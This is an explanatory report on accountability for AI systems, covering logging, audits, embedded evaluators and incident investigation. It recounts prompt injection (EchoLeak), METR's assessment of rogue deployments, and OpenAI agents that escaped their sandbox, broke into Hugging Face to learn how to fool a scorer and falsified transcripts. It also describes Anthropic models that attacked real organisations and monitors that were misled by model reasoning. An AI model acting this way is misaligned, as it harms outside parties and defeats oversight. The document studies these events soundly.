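Outsiders often lack the information to explain why a system failed. In 2025 security researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's defences had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the model's inputs and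 reasoning. They would also need a history of changes to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

The framework is a proposal, and its list of causes is admittedly incomplete. It is still useful to deployers, who have to decide what to log before they know what will go wrong. Even a developer with full access may not be able to determine what caused a failure. After the update that made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had looked beneficial individually might have caused the problem in combination.

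### When records mislead

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can give investigators useful evidence, though it is not always reliable. One OpenAI agent wrote down a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests, and most of the rule-breaking agents that Lee and colleagues examined had written down the rule before breaking it. However, Ezell and colleagues cite research from 2023 showing that a model's stated reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer, and a 2025 finding that penalising models for writing about cheating can teach them to hide it.

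Investigators therefore do better to treat stated reasoning as a clue to test. In the refund case, the assistant might have written that the customer qualified under the policy, without mentioning the hidden line. Investigators could run the same request 100 times with the line and 100 times without it. If the assistant sought the refund in 60 runs with the line and 2 without it, the line almost certainly mattered, whatever the model wrote. A log alone cannot establish this because, as Ojewale and colleagues point out, it shows the order of events and not which event caused which. The test requires the same model version, settings and documents, so investigators cannot run it if the developer has withdrawn that version and will not give them access.

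Logs may also be incomplete because the developer, the integrator and the bank each hold only some of the entries. When someone copies an agent's answer into an email or a complaints system, they usually leave out the details of how the agent produced it. A shared case number would let the firms match their entries. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a firm could also give others a signed reference to an entry, with a few harmless details, so they can verify that the entry exists without seeing confidential content.

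Filling gaps in a record afterwards works much less well. Nian and colleagues describe a technique that hides statistical marks in agents' text so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote which part. With four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. In a harsher test without any agent names, it identified the right agent only 21.5–24.5% of the time. Even perfect attribution could not show whether anyone had approved a payment.

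An agent that can edit its own log might also delete entries, either by mistake or because it followed a planted instruction, and an employee might delete them to avoid blame. The bank should therefore have separate software record each action, and keep the record where neither the assistant nor its owner's team can change it. Stronger storage makes any later alteration detectable, and the strongest lets an outsider check for alterations without trusting the bank. Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed protected records in this way.

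The added delay is a poor reason not to keep such records. In one test, software that checked each tool call and wrote a protected record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. However, protected storage shows only that nobody changed an entry after the software wrote it, so it won't reveal that the software recorded the wrong amount.

### Privacy and retention

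The records a bank uses to investigate one fraud also contain other customers' debts, illnesses and family troubles. The more the bank logs, and the longer it keeps those records, the more a thief or a curious employee could find.

One reply is to split the record, as Ojewale and colleagues propose. The main log can hold short redacted summaries, while the full text stays in a separate store that fewer people can open. The system can also log who inspected or exported anything. Each summary comes with a *hash*, a short code computed from the full text, which lets an investigator confirm that a copy is genuine. But a hash cannot bring back deleted text, and a summary of the fraudster's letter could easily omit the hidden line, so the bank needs to keep the original long enough to investigate.

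Ezell and colleagues recommend that firms keep logs for a fixed default period and extend it if something needs investigating. Firms would keep logs longer in riskier settings, such as when agents make purchases or help with financial decisions. Incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the complete ones. This seems a reasonable compromise if the default period is longer than problems usually take to surface.

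Developers may not keep records long enough for that. In May 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Approved customers could also arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing unless the law required it. Under the 30-day default, the developer would have deleted its copy of the refund conversation by the time the fraud team looked for it, so the bank would need its own.

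### Logging duties in the EU

The EU AI Act sets minimum periods for keeping records from high-risk systems, such as the bank's loan scoring. *Article 12*, the Act's record-keeping rule as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and major modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by physical features. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

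The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' duties, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the rules for providers in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*.

| Who | What they must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Technical documents and records of its quality management | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
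| Deployer of a high-risk system | Automatic logs under its control | Six months |

Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the six-month period. Banks must keep these logs as part of their financial records. Six months may be too short for other deployers, because someone treated unfairly by a system may not suspect it until much later.

None of these duties applies yet, because the EU postponed them in a regulation dated 8 July 2026. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank that launched a loan-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design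 could therefore avoid the logging duties altogether.

The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office order firms it supervises to keep data and documents it needs to check compliance. These firms are mainly very large online platforms and search engines, and companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

### Model cards, system cards and agent identifiers

People who cannot see a log have to rely on what developers publish. A *model card* is a short document that describes one model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A *system card* usually also describes how the model behaved with its safeguards and tools. An *agent identifier* is a name or code that shows which agent took an action or sent a request.

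| | Deployer | Investigator | Person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Whether the developer tested the model for a similar use | Which limits the developer knew about at release | Little about their own case |
| System card | How well the safeguards worked in the developer's tests | Which failures the developer had looked for | Little about their own case |
| Agent identifier | Which of its agents acted | Which firm's logs to ask for | Whether software contacted them, and whose |

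Both kinds of card describe a system at one point in time, and neither covers the prompt and tools that the bank added. A customer who has lost money would find a reference number more useful, if staff can use it to find the right log entries. The customer also has to know that software was involved. Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when one of the Act's listed high-risk systems makes or helps make a decision about them.

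Inside the bank, the assistant's own account identifies it. Identification is harder on the open web, where a program normally names itself to websites in a line of text that any other program can copy. A digital signature is much harder to fake, because the website can check it against a key that the developer has published. Even a valid signature identifies only the product, so an investigator still needs the operator's log to find out which user gave the instruction.

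*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. Only seven published stable names and network addresses that a website could check, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon has threatened legal action over Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, because it did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant. Even if this argument justifies access, a shop that receives a fraudulent order still needs to know whom to ask about it.

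### How much developers disclose

For the index, Staufer and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of the 30 agents. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 items. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published no internal safety test results for 25 agents, and there was no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items.

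Business products disclosed the least, with information missing for 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, but the public documents for many of the business products did not make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. A bank should find this out before it buys one, because it can log only the activity that the product exposes.

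Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, so a blank entry means only that they found no public information. The developer may still have the safeguard. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Disclosure about the underlying models is similarly uneven. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual survey, reported that developers' average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the survey, which added companies and, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains, changed its criteria. But Meta, which was scored in both years, fell from 60 to 31. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, so companies evidently have a lot of choice about how much they publish. The use and effects of models after release were among the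 topics developers disclosed least about, and these are often what an investigator most needs to know.

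## Audits and outside evaluators

Developers choose what goes into a system card, so anyone who wants to know more has to rely on someone the company has given access. An *outside evaluator* is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests or audits the developer's models or practices. It can see information that the public cannot, but usually on terms the developer helped to write.

### What an audit can cover

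In *Auditing large language models* (2023), Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi distinguish three kinds of audit. A *governance audit* examines how the developer assigns responsibility and manages risk. A *model audit* tests the model after training and before release. An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, in the setting where people use it.

For the bank's refund assistant, a model audit could measure how often the model obeys instructions hidden in a letter. The bank would also need an application audit to measure how much money it would lose, because that depends on the refund tool and its limits. A governance audit could check whether anyone at the developer can hold back a model that performs badly in tests.

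Mökander and colleagues want each kind of audit to inform the others. For example, if a model audit finds that the model follows hidden instructions more often in long documents, the application auditor knows to test long letters. Customers should ask which kind of audit a vendor is advertising, because a good result in one is weak evidence about the others.

### The steps of an outside audit

Suppose the bank hires an outside firm to check the claim in its safety case that a fraudster could take at most £1,000.

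| Step | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The bank and the auditors agree which claim to check and for which version of the assistant | They consider only fraudsters with one account |
| Access | The auditors get a test copy, the logs and time with employees | They get only the public chat window |
| Tests and document review | They attack the refund tool and compare its limits with the approved ones | The bank has prepared the assistant for tests it knew were coming |
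| Findings | They state what they tested, what they found and how sure they are | They report a pass without mentioning what they could not test |
| Right of reply | The bank corrects factual errors and adds comments | It presses them to soften a correct finding |
| Publication | The auditors publish a report and disclose any redactions | The bank releases only the favourable parts |
| Follow-up | The auditors return to check the repairs | Nobody checks |

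An auditor's access to a model limits what an audit can find. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only send prompts and read answers will miss problems. Auditors who can inspect a model's internal workings can attack it more effectively, and those who can see its documentation and training data can work out where to look for problems.

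Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, but evaluators have often received only the final version, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests come too late to catch failures like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. These tests also reveal little about the company's own monitoring, on which many of the risks depend.

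A leak could help a competitor or an attacker, so companies have some reason to be cautious. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, sorts confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows most of the steps in practice. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing as part of its evidence a survey about how people inside the company used them. METR objected to the small sample and how the questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It recommended a larger survey with more detailed answers.

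Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. METR published both reviews and recommended the first, which assessed Anthropic's original text. This seems the right way to handle a reply, because the company can correct its mistake while the public can still see it.

The follow-up, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and examined the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

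### METR's *Frontier Risk Report*

In May 2026 METR published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The report is closer to a governance audit than to a model test, because it looks at how the companies used and monitored their agents and was not tied to a model launch.

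All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They also gave METR unpublished information about what the models could do, how employees used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR also used findings from a separate exercise in which Anthropic had let testers attack its defences from inside the company.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its unpublished facts could appear in public, and could have those facts removed or made anonymous, but it had no right to approve the public report. METR sent all four companies a draft a week before publication and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

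METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but METR expected that to change considerably within months.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in this procedure. A company could withdraw without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it said that its need for good working relationships had affected some of these choices.

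A customer choosing between Google and OpenAI would therefore learn little from the report. Readers also cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing the likely findings. However, four competitors accepted a public finding about their industry that none of them could veto, which METR considered an improvement on earlier agreements.

The report did not require any of them to act. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was a related failure to control agents inside a company, though not the rogue deployment METR had described.

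### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The break-in led both companies to promise evaluators more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of *embedded evaluators* "ongoing, employee-like access". Such evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and can follow its training and safety work as it happens. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

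Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms.

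| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
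| Publication | METR publishes its assessments, and Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; anything learned from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information; METR can disclose this and whether its findings depended on it | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full text |

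OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix what they find. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw an attacker could use, but much less so for a finding that the company has broken a promise. At Anthropic, METR's first assessment under high access ended on 29 October and the report appeared on 5 November, so any delay was short.

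Neither METR nor Transluce takes payment for this work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, devices and workspace. SecureBio, which also evaluates models for Anthropic, sometimes asks companies to cover its costs. It discloses this in its public reports and refuses funding that depends on the results.

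OpenAI's other two agreements, with METR and Goodfire, differ considerably. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, although Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

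Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who has not been pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This requirement would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

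METR had better access at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public saw little of it.

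A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. The company would not give the committee the full report. It accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off it was still assessing.

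Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals is serious, particularly when the information is about making AI research faster. Still, the committee could question the company but had to trust METR for the answer. Letting a few committee staff or government experts read the information confidentially might have protected it while still allowing a public body to check METR's reasoning.

### Evidence from mandatory audits

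Government requirements for audits may achieve little, as employers in New York City have shown. The city's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that helps employers select people for jobs or promotions. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

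The auditor divides the share of each group that the software selects by the share for the group with the highest share. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a very low one and keep using the software, although it might face a discrimination claim.

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

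The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An employer without a report might use no such software, might have decided that the law does not cover what it uses, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call *null compliance*. A public list of the software each employer uses would have made compliance much easier to check.

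For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people with experience of these audits. They concluded that the law did not clearly define which software it covered or what made an auditor independent, so the firms involved decided for themselves.

The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. City officials had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. So few complaints are poor evidence that employers complied, because the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls about the law, and applicants often don't know that software rejected them.

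Mandatory audits can work better when the company does not choose the auditor. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay firms to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One kept the usual system. In the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements.

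Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It is still much stronger evidence than anything available on audits of AI.

An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund fairly easily. Repeating the measurements is harder. A second auditor can easily rerun an attack on the bank's refund tool, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control.

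### Objections to the current evaluators

An invited evaluator can stay only as long as the company wants it there. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves its members to decide when they are appropriate.

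Conflicts of interest can remain even without payment. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants generally could not audit people they had lived with or dated. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. OpenAI's arrangements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In Goodfire's case, however, Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for over $5 billion.

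A stricter rule that excluded everyone with social ties to AI companies might leave evaluators who were independent but could not recognise a bad test. Few people know how to test the most capable models, and many of them have worked at those companies or have friends there. The evaluation teams are already small for the size of the task, and METR is dividing its staff between Anthropic and OpenAI.

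Outside reviews may also reassure people without testing much. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, would rather have evaluators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safeguards that work, and scientists outside the industry could reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluator had done a good job.

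Cotra is probably right about the priority, at least for risks nobody yet knows how to measure. A clean audit opinion on a vague claim could do more harm than no opinion. But evaluators can publish only what the company lets them, and Anthropic's redactions in November removed much of the evidence that Cotra's approach depends on. Verification also works well enough for narrower claims, such as whether a company monitored every internal agent or published a report on time.

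### Accreditation and assurance levels

One remedy is to describe more precisely how thorough an audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels*, which range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Customers and insurers could then distinguish a six-week pilot from oversight closer to banking supervision. The AI Evaluator Forum has also published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum conditions for evaluators' work, and Transluce will use it to report the conditions at OpenAI.

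*Accreditation* means a recognised body checks whether an auditor is competent and independent. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, already sets requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Accreditation suits governance audits better than tests for dangerous abilities, where methods change quickly and a fixed list of qualifications could soon be out of date.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes a more ambitious system in which governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators. Competition between regulators might produce better methods than a government office could, but companies might also look for the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to check results and withdraw licences.

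California considered a voluntary version in SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies, which later drafts called *independent verification organisations*, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage, and so a strong reason to take part. But an injured person might have lost a case because a private body had approved the system too readily. The bill stalled that year, and California instead enacted SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and explain how they use outside evaluators, but does not require an audit.

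The VET AI Act, which Senator John Hickenlooper introduced in Congress in 2024, would have required NIST to write voluntary guidelines for internal and outside evaluators. An advisory committee would also have recommended criteria for certifying evaluators. The bill did not become law in that Congress, and Hickenlooper reintroduced it in 2025.

Licensing came up again in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

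A strict licensing scheme could exclude the few groups that can do this work, which is a reason to leave licences out for now. But if the law requires an evaluation and lets the developer pick any evaluator, a developer under pressure to launch has an incentive to pick a lenient one. Congress could reduce that risk without full licensing by letting a public body reject evaluators, or by having it assign them and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. The researchers used the second approach with auditors in Gujarat.

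## Handling, reporting and investigating incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access partly because of failures in 2026 that both companies had been slow to notice. An *incident* is an event in which an LLM system caused harm, or could have caused harm by acting outside its authority. Organisations cannot prevent every incident, but they can decide beforehand who will stop the system, who will investigate and whom to tell.

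### From the first complaint to the published report

Suppose that late on a Friday a customer tells the bank that its assistant has sent them a stranger's account statement.

| Step | Who is responsible | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Complaints staff and the monitoring team | Recognise that the complaint describes an incident and alert the responder on duty |
| Stop | Responder on duty | Suspend the assistant without waiting for its owner |
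| Preserve evidence | Security team | Copy logs, settings and documents before anyone changes them |
| Notify | Data protection officer for the regulator, head of customer service for customers | Tell them what the bank knows so far, and correct it later |
| Find causes | Investigator from outside the owner's team, with the integrator and developer | Establish what happened and why nobody caught it sooner |
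| Repair | Head of customer service, with the risk team's consent to restart | Fix the causes, add the failure to the test set and compensate customers |
| Publish | A senior executive | Tell other firms enough to avoid the same failure |

On Friday night the responder cannot know whether one customer or 10,000 received the wrong statement, so the bank's plan should classify incidents by how bad they could turn out to be. Any leak of one customer's data to another would count as serious until someone showed otherwise.

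Ending the assistant's program may erase evidence held in memory, and restoring an earlier version may overwrite the faulty settings. The responder can often preserve this evidence by cutting the assistant's connections and leaving the program running for the security team to copy.

The bank will also have to notify people before it understands the cause, which may take weeks to find. UK data protection law normally gives it 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach to tell the regulator, and it must tell customers without undue delay if the breach puts them at high risk. The law lets the bank supply information in stages, so the first notice can be short. The integrator and developer also need early notice, because the same fault may be affecting their other customers.

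Investigators should look beyond the first mistake they find. If a bank clerk wrongly filed a complaint as a routine error, the bank needs to find out whether the clerk had instructions for such complaints and someone to call. If either was missing, retraining the clerk would not fix that. The system's owner should not lead the investigation, because the owner's own decisions may be among the causes.

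### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while working through a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Their test environment should have kept them off the internet. A technical report OpenAI published on 26 August gives most of the dates of the incident.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
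| 27 June | A security alert fires; responders trace the activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | A shared internal service has failed, and responders discover that agents had taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 8 July | The attack begins |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
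| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert fires at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility |

Hugging Face had by then reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI learned what its agents had done a week after they had finished, and partly by luck, because the alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have found out from Hugging Face.

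People at OpenAI had seen worrying signs well before 8 July, but no one with authority connected them. The responders on 27 June knew that agents were using a message board. When other responders dealt with the failed service eight days later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the weaknesses it had found, told the software's maker and restarted the evaluations two days later. It had not asked why its agents kept attacking the software, and on 8 July they found another way out.

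OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of these signals. The employees who let the June run continue made a poor decision, but the managers who designed the process bear most of the responsibility. OpenAI is only now writing down which agent behaviours require escalation, which suggests that the staff on duty had been relying on their own judgement.

Stopping the model also took longer than stopping the evaluation. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July it found another version still running. An up-to-date inventory of models would probably have prevented this.

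The most useful change since then is that OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. In June, by contrast, responders needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building tools to halt whole classes of evaluation at once, and to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert. A new protocol is meant to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

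OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI tuned the monitoring after learning what to look for. Anthropic ran a similar check on its own incidents and found that a new monitor of this kind would have missed the worst one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the same behaviour.

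OpenAI was slower than Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, to explain what had happened. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts in late July. OpenAI's full report came four weeks later and still omitted the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

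### The outside investigation

OpenAI also asked outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, agreed terms on 29 July. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

| Term | What the investigators got |
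|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, though almost all the data came from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, covering which models took part, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed |
| Time on site | Six days over three visits |
| Access | About 1,300 agent transcripts, the contents of the main message board and conversations with nine researchers |
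| Missing access | No ability to run the main model or to search OpenAI's systems directly |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis |

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. These agents had found other ways to produce the right answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

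Some of the evidence was unreliable because agents had falsified actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The falsifications that the investigators noticed were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot. The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that they could not rule out being misled by Sol. Using another developer's model would have reduced this risk, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with a competitor's system.

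In a letter to Sam Altman, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) objected that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of a longer operation. The letter cites other researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and who suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. Blumenthal also asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches.

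The investigators could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face but not why OpenAI let the evaluation continue after 27 June, because OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope. The second question matters more to an accountability forum.

In OpenAI's defence, it invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate, and the number of transcripts rose from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI redacted some context about how the main model was trained, but the team reported no important redactions beyond those it had noted. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent. It was certainly better than an internal report alone, but it was a study of the models' behaviour, not an independent finding about the company.

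According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log all such incidents and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for the origins of the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take months and suggests releasing basic facts from a narrower investigation first. It had already documented 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so developers would need some way to choose which to investigate in depth.

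### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic then disclosed problems several times between July and October.

| Disclosure | What Anthropic reported | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Three incidents in which models broke into real organisations during hacking tests | Stopped all its hacking evaluations and notified those affected |
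| September | A fourth incident, from January, and a harsher judgement of the models | Agreed to an investigation by METR |
| October | Unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip to the police | Suspended live internet access in internal evaluations |

Anthropic's initial response was quick once it began looking, but it took about three months to discover the earliest incident, which dated from April. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic started reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, stopped the evaluations that day and identified all three incidents the next. It contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything.

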